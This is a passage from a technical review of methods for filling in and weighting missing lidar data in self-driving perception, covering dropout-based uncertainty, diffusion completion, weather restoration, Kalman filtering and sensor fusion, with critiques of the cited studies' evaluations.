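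Dropout switches units off at random. Engineers normally use it only during training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, which gives 50 slightly different networks. Their outputs tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and differ where it did not, so the spread mainly estimates epistemic uncertainty.

The limit on σ grows with distance. It is 0.3 metres for a point 10 metres away and 1.2 metres for a point 40 metres away. Suppose that at the edge of the van, half of the runs give 12 metres and half give 30. The mean is 21 metres, and the limit at that distance is 0.63 metres. The standard deviation is 9 metres, so the method deletes the point.

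Shan and colleagues trained the network only on scans from a simulated town, then tested it on 8,825 real scans from San Francisco. The rule deleted 2.4% of the cells when the network received half of the rows, 8.4% when it received a quarter, and 15.7% when it received an eighth. The spread thus grew as the data became scarcer, as an uncertainty estimate should.

It is a poor guide to the size of the error, though. Shan and colleagues applied the same rule to SR-ResNet, a network designed to sharpen photographs. Before any deletion, the two networks had almost identical average errors, yet the rule deleted 17.7% of SR-ResNet's cells, about twice as many as it deleted from the other network. Shan and colleagues chose the factor of 0.03 because it gave the most accurate maps, and it does not mean that the remaining points are correct to within 3%.

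*TULIP* (Yang, Pfreundschuh and colleagues, 2023) kept the 50 runs and the deletion rule but replaced the network with a transformer, which blurs edges less. On KITTI, a German driving dataset, deleting the uncertain points reduced the average error from 0.423 to 0.419 and raised the overlap with the true scan from 40.8% to 41.7%. Dividing the range image into single-row strips instead of square patches reduced the error much more, from 0.625 to 0.481. Nearly all of TULIP's improvement therefore came from the better network.

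For another dataset, recorded with a different lidar, they lowered the factor from 0.03 to 0.0005. Taken literally, this allows a spread of only 2 centimetres at 40 metres. A factor that needs to change 60-fold between sensors has no fixed relation to the real error, and nobody could set it in advance for a sensor in fog.

Running a network 50 times is also slow. TULIP takes 1.13 seconds per scan even with the runs in parallel, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 16 metres in that time. Shan and colleagues report 6 milliseconds per image for their own network but do not say whether this covers all 50 runs. Yang and colleagues timed that network at 1.16 seconds.

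### Better detection on filled scans

Yang and colleagues also ran the filled scans through PointPillars, an object detector trained on full 64-row scans. The scores are average precision over cars, cyclists and pedestrians at KITTI's "moderate" difficulty level.

| Input to the detector | Score |
|---|---|
| 16 measured rows | 9.0 |
| 64 rows, filled by Shan and colleagues' network | 24.2 |
| 64 rows, filled by TULIP | 37.6 |
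| 64 rows, filled by a larger TULIP | 41.3 |
| 64 measured rows | 62.8 |

The larger TULIP recovers about 60% of the detection score lost to the missing rows. This is good evidence that imputation can improve detection, at least for a detector that expects 64 rows. A detector trained on 16-row scans would probably have scored well above 9.0 without any imputation, but the comparison does not include one.

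These gaps are also much easier to fill than the gaps that weather leaves. The missing rows are evenly spaced, so every empty cell has a measured row close by, and whether a reading is missing does not depend on the object the beam would have hit. Neither is true in fog. TULIP's lead over older methods disappears beyond 30 metres, where the points in neighbouring cells of the range image are far apart. In one cluttered scene, it completely failed to reconstruct a car.

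### Rejected points look like empty space

A cell set to zero is ambiguous, because zero already has a meaning. Shan and colleagues state that a zero may stand for a rejected estimate, a hidden object or an object out of range. None of these produces a point, so the next program in the chain cannot tell them apart.

Suppose that the 50 runs place a pedestrian's coat at 40 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The limit there is 1.2 metres, so the method sets the cell to zero, discarding both the estimate and its uncertainty. A planner could have used the information that something was probably at 40 metres, give or take 1.5, but it receives the same data as for an open road. If the standard deviation had been 1.1 metres, the method would have kept the point but discarded its uncertainty, so the point would have looked exactly like one that the lidar had measured to within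 5 centimetres.

This does less harm when building 3D maps, which was Shan and colleagues' purpose. Each map cell is free, occupied or unknown, so a deleted point leaves part of the map unknown, whereas most object detectors have no "unknown" state.

Storing the uncertainty would take little space. A range image of 64 by 1,024 cells has 65,536 entries. Two bytes per cell for the standard deviation and one for the origin of the value (measured, estimated, rejected or no return) would add about 200 kilobytes to a scan. Most of the effort would go into building and training a detector that uses the extra values.

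### Drawing several complete scans

Generative models offer another way to obtain a spread. Such a model learns which complete scans are common and which are rare. It can then propose contents for a gap that fit the readings around it. With o for the surviving readings and m for the missing ones, the model should draw from

p(m | o) ∝ p(o | m) · p(m)

where p(m) is how common such contents are in general, and p(o | m) is how well they fit the surviving readings.

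Drawing 20 plausible scans instead of one shows how much they differ. For example, 14 of the 20 might place a car at 22 metres in some cell, while the other 6 show the wall behind it at 35 metres. The mean is 25.9 metres, where there is nothing, so it is better to keep the draws themselves. They give an estimated 70% chance of a car at 22 metres, which a planner could act on, though the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well calibrated the draws are.

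*Learning to Drop Points for LiDAR Scan Synthesis* (Nakashima and Kurazume, 2021) describes an early model of this kind, a generative adversarial network in which one network generates scans and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Glass and dark paint leave many small gaps in real scans, which make the underlying shapes hard to learn. The generator therefore outputs two maps, one giving the distance in every cell, with no gaps, and the other giving the probability that the beam in that cell returns. The program then deletes cells from the distance map at random according to these probabilities and passes only the result to the second network. This lets the generator learn complete surfaces from incomplete scans.

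To repair a scan, the program searches for the generator input that best reproduces the surviving readings. This takes 1,000 steps, or about 4 seconds. On undamaged test scans from KITTI, the average error was 7.4% of the distance, compared with 19.9% for a version without the second map. These errors were measured on the same readings that the search used. For scans with 90% of the points deleted, or with 56 of the 64 rows missing, Nakashima and Kurazume show pictures but give no error figures. They note that distant objects and thin structures are sometimes missing from the repaired scans.

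The search ends with one scan, so it gives no spread in the distances. The second map gives the chance of a return, not the error of an estimate. It could still help with missing data, because a missing return is evidence of what is there. Suppose that in light fog the road surface returns 80% of the beams and a black car returns 5% (invented numbers). A missing return is then almost five times as likely from a black car as from the road (0.95/0.20). If the chance that a cell contains such a car is one in 1,000, a missing return raises it to about one in 200, and more missing returns in adjacent cells would raise it further. Nakashima and Kurazume's search doesn't use this evidence, because it skips the missing cells. Using it in fog would also require return probabilities learned from foggy scans.

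### Diffusion and flow matching

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which turn noise into data in small steps. LiDiff, a method from 2024, is the usual starting point for lidar. It is trained on complete scenes, made by overlaying many scans of the same street. During training, every point in a scene is shifted by a random amount, and a network learns to predict the shift so that it can be undone. In use, LiDiff has only a single scan, so it copies each point ten times and scatters the copies. The network then moves them onto surfaces in 50 steps.

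The network has thus learned from scattered complete scenes but works on scattered copies of a sparse scan. Matteazzi and Tutsch (2026), in *LiFlow*, remove this mismatch by using the scattered copies in training as well. Their method, flow matching, learns a velocity for each point. If a copy starts at x₀ and the nearest point of the complete scene is n, then the point should travel along the straight line

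x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · n

as t goes from 0 to 1, so its velocity is n − x₀. A copy that starts half a metre behind a wall moves 5 centimetres towards it in each of ten steps. Several copies may share the same nearest point and pile up there, so a second term in the training rewards covering the whole scene.

Even so, all the copies start near surviving returns, with a scatter of about a metre. Where fog has removed every return over a stretch of 20 metres, hardly any copies start inside the gap, so the method would probably fill it poorly.

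*PatchScene* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the space around the car into small cubes and fills it in patches of 20 by 20 metres, working outwards from the sensor and using each finished ring to guide the next. This gave an error of 0.319 metres, compared with 0.391 when working inwards, presumably because the densest and most reliable data lie close to the car. Snow and fog also produce most of their false returns near the car, so in bad weather this order could carry errors outwards.

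Researchers in this field usually measure error with the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each output point to the nearest point of the true scene, then does the same in the other direction. The results below are for one sequence of SemanticKITTI, a labelled version of KITTI. For comparison, they include LiNeXt, a fast method that does not use diffusion, and the method from *CloudDiffusion* (Agbasiere, Sannikov and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to work in a single step.

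| Method | Chamfer distance (m) | Overlap with the true scene, 20 cm cubes | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiff, refined | 0.375 | 23.0% | 27.2 s |
| LiFlow, refined | 0.228 | 25.1% | 7.4 s |
| PatchScene | 0.319 | 38.2% | not reported |
| CloudDiffusion | 0.496 | not reported | 0.21 s |
| LiNeXt | 0.149 | not reported | 0.17 s |

"Refined" means a second network adds more points at the end. The times were measured on different graphics cards, and those for LiDiff and LiFlow also come from a different dataset. The ranking depends on the measure, as LiFlow has a lower Chamfer distance than PatchScene but much less overlap. Even the fastest of these methods is too slow to keep up with a lidar that delivers ten scans a second.

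CloudDiffusion starts from a set of coordinates and moves them onto surfaces. In the main experiments, those coordinates are the true complete scene with some noise added. The signal-to-noise ratio is 8.7, so the input already contains most of the answer. A car on the road has no true scene to start from. Agbasiere and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested a version that starts from the partial scan alone. The squared Chamfer distance was 0.024 square metres when starting from the noisy true scene and 0.97 when starting from the partial scan, after some extra training. The typical error therefore rises from roughly 15 centimetres to a metre. The partial-scan version, the only one relevant to use in a car, is still competitive with LiDiff, which scored 2.32 on the same frames.

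The paper also shows how much the measured error can depend on the reference scenes used as ground truth. Agbasiere and colleagues cleaned up these scenes by aligning the overlaid scans more carefully, and the error fell from 0.396 to 0.024 square metres. They attribute most of the drop to the denser, more compact reference, and found that training on the cleaner scenes improved the predictions by only about 8%.

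### Which of these methods report a spread

Diffusion and flow models can produce many different completions of one scan, which is often given as a reason for using them. Yet LiFlow, CloudDiffusion and PatchScene report results for single completions, without a spread for each point. PatchScene's "confidence-guided" step calculates confidence as a ratio of point densities in two successive scans. It uses this ratio to blend the scans but does not output it.

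Time is one obstacle. Agbasiere and colleagues measured 20.6 seconds for one LiDiff completion, so 20 completions would take almost seven minutes. CloudDiffusion could produce 20 in under two seconds because the slowest part, encoding the scan, needs to run only once. But the researchers note that predicting in a single step limits the diversity of the output. The spread of the 20 completions might then be smaller than the evidence justifies.

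All three papers also deal with the gaps that distance and obstructions leave in ordinary scans. None of their tests covers fog, rain or snow.

### Restoring scans damaged by weather

*Weather-Robust LiDAR Perception* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) presents LTDNet, a network that repairs scans damaged by weather. It takes the range image of a damaged scan and outputs an estimate of the clean one, removing false returns and filling in lost ones in the same pass. One part of the network estimates what kind of damage the scan has and adjusts the rest of the network accordingly. Another part estimates the probability that each output point should be kept, and removes implausible points. Processing a scan takes about 40 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a moving car.

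Sun and colleagues tested it with three detectors trained only on clear-weather scans. These are the average precision scores of one detector, PV-RCNN, for vehicles up to 80 metres away. The scans come from the RADIATE and DENSE datasets, and DSOR is the outlier filter by Kurup and Bos.

| Weather and dataset | Damaged scan | After DSOR | After LTDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, RADIATE | 38.4 | 39.2 | 43.3 |
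| Fog, RADIATE | 33.3 | 33.7 | 35.3 |
| Snow, RADIATE | 36.5 | 38.0 | 41.8 |
| Rain, DENSE | 44.5 | 44.7 | 47.8 |
| Fog, DENSE | 39.7 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| Snow, DENSE | 42.9 | 43.9 | 47.8 |

LTDNet raised detection scores by 2 to 6 points across all three detectors, while the filters mostly added less than 2. LTDNet and the filters removed noise about equally well, scoring around 90 out of 100. The filters cannot restore lidar points lost to the weather, so LTDNet's additional gain probably comes from the points it restores. PV-RCNN gained least in fog on RADIATE, whose lidar provides less data because it has 32 rows, compared with 64 for DENSE.

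Sun and colleagues write that they measured detection in real bad weather, but the results table uses the names of their simulated datasets, so it is unclear which kind of weather these numbers describe. If the weather was simulated, LTDNet had an advantage because it was trained on output from the same simulator. The results cover only vehicles. They also include no score for the undamaged scans, so we cannot tell how much of the lost detection performance LTDNet recovers.

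Another missing comparison is with a detector trained on damaged scans. For camera images, Panwar and colleagues found that training the detector on foggy images helped far more than removing the fog. If the same holds for lidar, the simplest use of simulated weather would be to train the detector on it and skip restoration.

LTDNet assigns each point a probability but uses it only to remove points. Adding this step raised PV-RCNN's score from 42.4 to 43.1 in a test of the network's components. The paper's training objective measures only the error in distance, so there is no particular reason to expect that 80% of the points with a probability of 0.8 are real. The detector receives a cleaned scan that doesn't show which points LTDNet generated.

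### Learning from simulated weather

A network like LTDNet needs pairs of scans of the same scene, one damaged and one clean. Real pairs are rare because a car would have to record the scene from the same place in fog and in clear air, with every other car and pedestrian in the same position. Sun and colleagues therefore damage clean scans with LISA, a program that calculates how rain, fog and snow weaken and scatter each laser beam. They use three kinds of weather at three levels of severity.

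The network then learns to undo the corruption that LISA simulates. Real weather can also corrupt a scan in ways that LISA does not simulate. Likely examples are patchy fog, puddles and snow lying on cars. Because the network was not trained on these effects, it may change correct readings or leave wrong ones in place.

A fog chamber could supply some real pairs of foggy and clear scans, because a scene with parked cars and dummies stays the same while the fog clears. Such scenes are short, and there would probably be too few for training but enough to check whether a network trained on simulated fog can repair scans taken in real fog.

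### Uncertainty that guides the generation

The word "uncertainty" in a paper's title does not always refer to the points that the method generates. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *U4D*, use a map of uncertainty to decide where a generative model should begin. A separate network first labels every point of a real scan as road, car, vegetation and so on, with a probability D for each class. The uncertainty of a point is the entropy of these probabilities,

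H = −Σ D · log D

which is 0.69 if a point is equally likely to be car or bush, and 0.10 if the odds are 98 to 2. The program selects the points with the highest entropy, which are 20% of the scan in one dataset and 5% in another. One diffusion model learns to generate these difficult regions and a second learns to build the rest of the scene around them.

Here, knowing where the data are difficult improves the generated scans, but only by 5%. A measure of how far they differ from real scans fell from 235.9 to 224.0, while selecting regions at random lowered it only to 235.2.

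But the entropy describes uncertainty about a measured point's class. The lidar may have measured the distance to that point almost perfectly even when the entropy is high, and a generated point could look clearly like road and still be 10 metres off. U4D does not rate the reliability of its generated points. It creates new scenes as training data for other networks, taking 8.9 seconds per frame, and was not built to repair a particular scan from a moving car.

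### Invented and erased objects

If the surviving readings contain little information about a gap, p(o | m) is about the same for anything the gap might contain, so the fill depends mainly on p(m). The model therefore fills the gap with whatever is usual in such places. On a road, it fills in more road, even if the gap hides something unusual, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry or a child sitting on the tarmac.

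Drawing several scans does not solve this. If such an obstacle appears in one of 10,000 comparable gaps in the training data, there is a 99.8% chance that none of 20 draws contains it. All 20 then show an empty road at nearly the same distance, so their spread is close to zero. If fog hid the obstacle because it was dark, the true chance that the gap contains one is higher than one in 10,000, but a model trained on clear scans cannot learn that.

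Common objects can also be missing from the training data. Matteazzi and Tutsch build complete scenes in the standard way, deleting moving objects before overlaying the scans because a moving car would otherwise leave a smear. The complete scenes therefore contain parked cars but no moving cars or walking pedestrians. A network trained on them never has to complete a person crossing the road, and it is not penalized if it cannot.

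The opposite error is adding an object that does not exist. The *PatchScene* paper reports that ScoreLiDAR, a faster descendant of LiDiff, often produces such structures around the edges of objects. The paper also lists as a strength that PatchScene generates "more continuous and complete structures than the ground truth" in a sparse area. The extra structures may well be correct, since the ground truth has gaps too, but there are no measurements in those gaps to confirm them. A generated extension of a wall looks just as convincing when the real wall ends at a side street.

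Average errors barely reflect any of this. If a child accounts for 30 of the 180,000 points in the true scene, and the nearest surface in the completed scene is a metre from those points, the error averaged over the true points rises by less than 0.2 millimetres. For comparison, LiFlow's Chamfer distance is 228 millimetres. A more useful test would delete all returns from selected objects, including unusual ones, and count how many objects the method restores, how many it replaces with road and how large a spread it reports in each case. None of the papers on scene completion includes such a test.

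Filling a gap with road when it hides an object can be worse than leaving it empty. If a mapping program treats an estimated road point 40 metres ahead as a measurement, it marks all the space up to that point as free, even though the real beam may have hit someone in a dark coat at 25 metres. One safeguard is to let estimated points add obstacles to the map but never clear space. The car would then brake for some objects that do not exist, but it would not drive into a gap because an estimated point had marked it as free. The software must label every estimated point for this to work, and it needs other evidence, such as earlier scans or radar, to find out what is in the gap.

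## Predicting missing input from recent frames

Earlier scans are often the best evidence of what a gap in the current scan contains. If the lidar measured a car 30 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago, the car is still roughly there, even if the current scan has no returns from it. That inference weakens with each scan that misses the car, so the stated uncertainty should grow during the gap. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking tool since the 1960s, uses a formula to calculate this growth. Newer methods use neural networks to predict whole feature maps rather than single positions, and nothing guarantees that their uncertainty grows with the error.

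### The Kalman filter when measurements are lost

A Kalman filter stores an estimate x and a variance P, which is the expected squared error of x. For a single quantity, each time step works like this:

1. Predict: multiply x by a growth factor a, which describes how the quantity changes from one step to the next. Replace P with a²P + Q, where Q is the variance of the random changes during the step.
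2. Correct: when a measurement y with error variance R arrives, compute the weight K = P/(P + R). Replace x with x + K(y − x), and P with (1 − K)P.

Suppose the predicted distance to a car is 30 metres with a variance of 1, and the lidar measures 29 metres with a variance of 0.25. The Kalman gain K is then 0.8, the new estimate is 29.2 metres, and its variance drops to 0.2.

If no measurement arrives, the filter skips the second step. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues derived this rule in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004) by inserting a dummy measurement and letting its variance R go to infinity, which makes K zero. The same formula can handle a doubtful reading. If fog raises the variance of the lidar's 29-metre reading from 0.25 to 9, K falls to 0.1 and the estimate moves by only 10 centimetres.

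Sinopoli and colleagues then asked how many measurements a filter can lose. They assumed that each one arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. Every miss multiplies the variance by a², and a run of misses gets less likely by a factor of 1 − λ with each step. The average variance therefore stays bounded only if (1 − λ)a² is below 1, or

λ > 1 − 1/a²

for a growth factor above 1. If a is 1.2, at least 31% of the measurements must arrive. In a simulation with a growth factor of magnitude 1.25, where the threshold is 36%, the error grew dramatically when 30% arrived but not when 40% did.

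Losses that come in bursts are more harmful. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, studied a model in which a gap starts with probability p at each step and ends with probability q. The average variance can stay bounded only if

a²(1 − q) < 1

and p does not appear in this condition. For a = 1.2, q must exceed 0.31, so the average gap must be shorter than about 3.3 steps, however rare gaps are. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, for example, 95% of the measurements arrive, but the average gap lasts five steps and the average variance grows without limit. When losses are independent, 31% is enough.

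### How quickly a car's position becomes uncertain

Both papers study data lost in wireless networks, and their thresholds apply to quantities whose errors multiply. For the position of a car at a roughly constant speed, the growth factor is 1, so the threshold is zero and the average variance stays bounded as long as some measurements keep arriving. The variance can still become too large for safe driving, so the important quantity for a car is how much the uncertainty grows within a single gap.

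If the filter knows the car's speed to within 1 metre per second, then after a gap of 1.5 seconds it has an extra 1.5 metres of uncertainty about the position. The car may also brake or accelerate during the gap. With standard deviations σₓ for the position at the start, σᵥ for the speed and σₐ for an unknown constant acceleration, the variance of the position after t seconds is

σₓ² + σᵥ²t² + σₐ²t⁴/4

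if the three errors are independent. The table uses 0.1 metres, 1 metre per second and 2 metres per second squared, which are invented but plausible values.

| Length of the gap | Uncertainty from speed | Uncertainty from acceleration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.1 m | 0.01 m | 0.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 m | 2.25 m | 2.7 m |
| 3 s | 3 m | 9 m | 9.5 m |

Radar can nearly eliminate the uncertainty in predicted position that comes from speed error. The radars in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019), a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, measure speed to within 0.1 kilometres an hour, which adds only 4 centimetres of position error over 1.5 seconds. The measurement covers only motion towards or away from the sensor, and it does not predict what the driver will do next. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared just as the data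 gap begins, after 1.5 seconds it will be 6.75 metres closer than a constant-speed prediction would place it.

A tracker also cannot predict objects it has not yet detected. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van during the gap, the tracker has no earlier position to extrapolate from, and the uncertainty estimates for the tracked cars do not reflect the pedestrian's presence.

### ModalPatch

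Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, predict features instead of positions. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes from sensor data before it draws any boxes, here arranged as a map with many values at each location. ModalPatch attaches to an existing detector that uses a lidar and cameras, and the detector itself stays unchanged. For each frame (one set of readings from the sensors), it works as follows:

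1. A memory for each sensor holds the feature maps from the last six frames.
2. If a sensor's data is missing, an attention network computes weighted averages of the stored features, taking them from a few learned positions around each location. Its output F̃ is the expected change since the last frame, so the predicted features are F̂(t) = F(t−1) + F̃(t).
3. A small network estimates a variance σ² for each location in the predicted map.
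4. A second attention network uses the lidar features to improve the camera features and the other way round, giving less weight to uncertain locations.
5. The memory stores the real features if the sensor delivered data, and the predicted ones if it did not.

Li, Ma and Li train the modules on complete recordings, in which the real features F are always available for comparison. They train the history predictor first, using the squared difference between prediction and reality,

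‖F̂ − F‖²

Then they freeze it and train the other two networks. The loss for the variance comes from the formula for a Gaussian distribution. At each location it is

½ · (‖F̂ − F‖²/σ² + log σ² + log 2π)

The log σ² term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere, as in the loss that Seppänen and colleagues use for snow. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the expected squared error. For example, if the squared error is 4, the loss without its constant part is 2.0 for σ² = 1, 1.2 for σ² = 4 and 1.5 for σ² = 16. A third loss sums the squared errors of the improved camera and lidar features. Both stages also include the detector's ordinary training loss to keep the features useful for finding objects.

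In the fusion step, an attention weight W becomes

W · (1 − softmax(σ))

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger fractions. If σ is 1, 1, 1 and 3 at four locations, the first three keep about 90% of their weight and the last keeps 29%. If σ is the same at all four, each keeps 75%, whether the common value is 1 or 100. The weights depend on differences in σ between locations, not on how uncertain the map is as a whole. If fog made the predicted lidar features equally unreliable everywhere, the lidar would have as much influence on the result as before.

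If the softmax runs over all of the map's thousands of locations, most of the fractions are tiny and most weights hardly change. The method does not use σ after the fusion step, and the detector draws its boxes from the improved features without any indication of which ones ModalPatch predicted.

### What history and uncertainty each contribute

Li, Ma and Li tested ModalPatch with four detectors on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They dropped the lidar and camera data independently of each other, in 10, 30 or 50% of frames. These are the mAP scores for 50%:

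| Detector | Nothing dropped | 50% dropped | 50% dropped, with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.24 | 35.49 | 46.32 |
| BEVFusion | 68.73 | 27.74 | 31.43 |
| CMT | 70.07 | 27.21 | 44.21 |
| MEFormer | 71.49 | 27.88 | 44.11 |

ModalPatch recovers almost 40% of the lost score for three of the detectors but only 9% for BEVFusion. It reduces the average speed slightly, from 5.33 to 4.90 frames a second.

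Filling in missing features clearly improves detection here, but the comparison is easy to win. At a drop rate of 50%, both sensors are missing in a quarter of all frames, which leaves a detector without memory no data. Three of the four detectors receive zeros in place of the missing data. Repeating the last frame's features or moving its boxes forward with a Kalman filter would also have helped. Li, Ma and Li cite Sinopoli and colleagues for the traditional approach, but they test neither alternative.

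The nuScenes score would penalise such simple methods fairly lightly. It counts a box as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A box that is 1.5 metres off, like the one after the 1.5-second gap above, is still within two of the four limits.

Li, Ma and Li also tested the parts of ModalPatch separately, again with half of the data dropped. The gains in mAP add up to the full improvement:

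| Part added | UniBEV | CMT |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from history | +6.55 | +13.24 |
| Fusion without uncertainty | +2.89 | +2.74 |
| Uncertainty in the fusion | +1.39 | +1.02 |

Uncertainty accounts for 13% of the improvement with UniBEV and 6% with CMT. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random drops, so it is unclear how much of a one-point difference is chance. Both detectors improved, which suggests that the effect is real but small. A fusion formula that reacted to the overall level of uncertainty might do better.

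When lidar was the only sensor and half of its scans were dropped, predicting the missing input from recent frames raised UniBEV's score from 23.85 to 36.62, compared with 58.16 when no scans were missing. CMT's score rose less, from 24.13 to 27.82.

### Random drops and lasting weather

When each frame has a 50% chance of being dropped, gaps in one sensor last two frames on average, and gaps in both sensors at once last 1.3. Caesar and colleagues annotated nuScenes at two frames a second, so if ModalPatch's six-frame memory holds these annotated frames, it covers three seconds, and the average gap in one sensor lasts one second. Only one gap in 64 lasts more than six frames, after which the memory contains only ModalPatch's own predictions. If the software treats the lidar as missing throughout ten minutes of fog, the memory contains only predictions after the first three seconds at this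 frame rate.

When several frames in a row are missing, the predicted uncertainty may grow more slowly than the error. During training, the memory always contains real features, so the variance network learns only how large the error is one frame after the last real data. Its input is the predicted features, without the age of the data behind them. Over ten missing frames, errors can accumulate at every step, but σ rises only if the predicted features happen to look unusual. A Kalman filter adds process noise Q at every step, so it needs no training examples of long gaps.

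Tests of forecasting methods indicate how quickly predictions lose accuracy. *OccStress* (2025) tests programs that forecast which cells of a 3D grid will be occupied, and by what kind of object. Even with clean input, the overlap between forecast and reality fell from 25.8% after one second to 10.6% after three for OccWorld, and from 48.0% to 32.8% for the better I²-World. In *FreeOcc* (2026), repeating the last frame lost accuracy much faster than the learned forecasts did. Learning the motion therefore makes sense, but even the best of these forecasts lose a good deal of accuracy within the three seconds that the memory covers.

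Sensors also keep running in fog. ModalPatch uses a sensor's real features whenever the sensor is available, so it would send a foggy scan, including the displaced returns, straight to the detector and into the memory, without any prediction or variance. Declaring the whole lidar missing would also discard the correct returns from nearby objects. ModalPatch decides whether to use real features for each sensor as a whole, but fog requires that decision for each region of the scan.

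In *ReSMap*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when bad frames enter a memory. Their program draws lane lines, road edges and crossings from six cameras and stored satellite images. They blanked some of the cameras throughout the test and compared the mAP for these map elements between a version with a memory of past camera features and one without.

| Cameras blanked | With memory | Without memory |
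|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 47.3 |
| Front camera | 50.3 | 44.2 |
| Three front cameras | 45.1 | 42.6 |
| All six | 32.9 | 40.1 |

The memory helps as long as some cameras work but hurts performance when none do. The ranking also reversed on a second dataset, where the version with memory fell from 75.8 to 30.9 and the other from 67.4 to 46.9. Kim and colleagues found that blank frames filled the memory and reduced the network's confidence in its camera features more than they did in the version without memory. The version with memory had also relied more on the cameras. ModalPatch would avoid this failure if the camera outage were identified, because it would store predictions instead of blank frames. It has no such protection against bad data from a sensor treated as available.

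*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the current camera features from the previous ones and the car's own motion, then uses the prediction to pick out what is still usable in the corrupted frame. In training, the previous frame is sometimes corrupted too, so the network learns to work from a flawed history. When the task was to mark vehicles on a map seen from above, simulated fog cut the overlap with the true vehicles from 33.0% to 9.9%, and RESBev raised it to 28.4%. The overlap was still 27.9% after 50 corrupted frames in a row, with each reconstruction serving as the history for the next. In snow, which was not part of the training, it fell only from 28.4% to 27.8%.

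This suggests that a memory full of reconstructions need not drift if the current frame still supplies some information. ModalPatch has no current frame from a missing sensor, so the result does not directly apply to it. The 50 frames also probably cover only a short time. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and has about 40 annotated frames, so a run of 50 must include unannotated frames. At the cameras' 12 frames a second, the run would last about four seconds.

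Some of the RESBev scores are oddly stable, since a method that relies on what remains visible would be expected to do worse when less is visible. Between the lightest and densest fog, the unaided program's overlap fell from 13.9% to 6.6%, while RESBev's fell only from 28.5% to 28.3%. When attached to a detector that also uses lidar, RESBev scored slightly higher with foggy camera images (71.98) than with clear ones (71.7). The long test used only cameras, so it doesn't show whether a lidar memory would be as stable in fog.

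Random drops also differ from weather in which objects they hide. If a whole scan is missing at random, the one before it probably shows the same cars and pedestrians. Fog hides dark and distant objects in scan after scan, so a pedestrian in a dark coat may never have entered the memory. Deleting single points at random doesn't imitate fog any better. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) deleted lidar points at random to imitate fog and rain, and detection from lidar alone held up fairly well until about 60% of them were gone. At that level, every object keeps about 40% of its points on average, whereas in fog, dark and distant objects would lose far more points than the rest.

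About a fifth of the annotated frames in nuScenes come from rainy drives, but Li, Ma and Li don't report their results by weather. The fault toolkit by Possenti and colleagues could provide a harder test, because it inserts bursts of consecutive faulty frames and can repeat the same bursts for every method. Bursts of one, three and ten seconds, with fog that dims and removes individual returns rather than whole scans, would show how long the predictions remain useful. Comparing ModalPatch's stated uncertainty, σ, with its actual error at each length would show whether the uncertainty grows as fast as the error.

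## Substituting and weighting other sensors

When a sensor fails for more than a few seconds, its earlier scans are of little use, but another sensor may still measure the scene. A radar can often detect a car that fog hides from the lidar. The software then has to weight each sensor and track which readings are measurements and which it has derived from another sensor.

### Combining two estimates

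Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, with results x₁ and x₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate weighted average is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its standard deviation σ follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The inverse-variance rule weights each sensor's estimate by the reciprocal of its variance. If a radar has a standard deviation of 1 metre and a lidar has one of 0.5 metres, their weights are 1 and 4. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of √(1/5), or about 0.45 metres, which is lower than either sensor's. The Kalman filter's correction step does the same calculation, with the prediction in place of one of the sensors.

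Like the Kalman filter, the rule can handle bad weather if the standard deviations are accurate. If the software still uses a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for the lidar in fog, it will give a displaced lidar reading four times the weight of the radar reading.

The other condition is that the sensors' errors are independent, which weather can violate. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only 1% of pedestrians, but if fog causes all the misses, that share could be close to 10%.

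### One measurement counted twice

Imputation can completely break the independence between the sensors' errors. Suppose fog removes the lidar's return from a car, and a network fills the gap with a distance predicted from the radar. The fusion program then receives a radar reading and a "lidar" reading, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the rule for combining independent readings gives a standard deviation of 0.71 metres. But the imputed reading copies the radar's error, so the true standard deviation is still 1 metre.

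For normally distributed errors, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate should contain the true distance about 95% of the time. Here the program's interval would be plus or minus 1.41 metres, which contains the true distance only 84% of the time. Copying the reading a second time would reduce the calculated standard deviation to 0.58 metres without adding any information.

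The imputed value may also draw on surviving lidar returns nearby, so it is only partly a copy of the other sensor's reading. If two readings have the same standard deviation σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With σ at 1 metre and ρ at 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.87 metres. In software, ρ is rarely known. A cautious method called covariance intersection works without it, and for two estimates of a single distance it amounts to keeping the more certain one.

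A simpler safeguard is to label each value with its origin, as suggested earlier. If a value were labelled "estimated from radar", the fusion program could avoid counting the same radar data twice.

### Weights from the data itself

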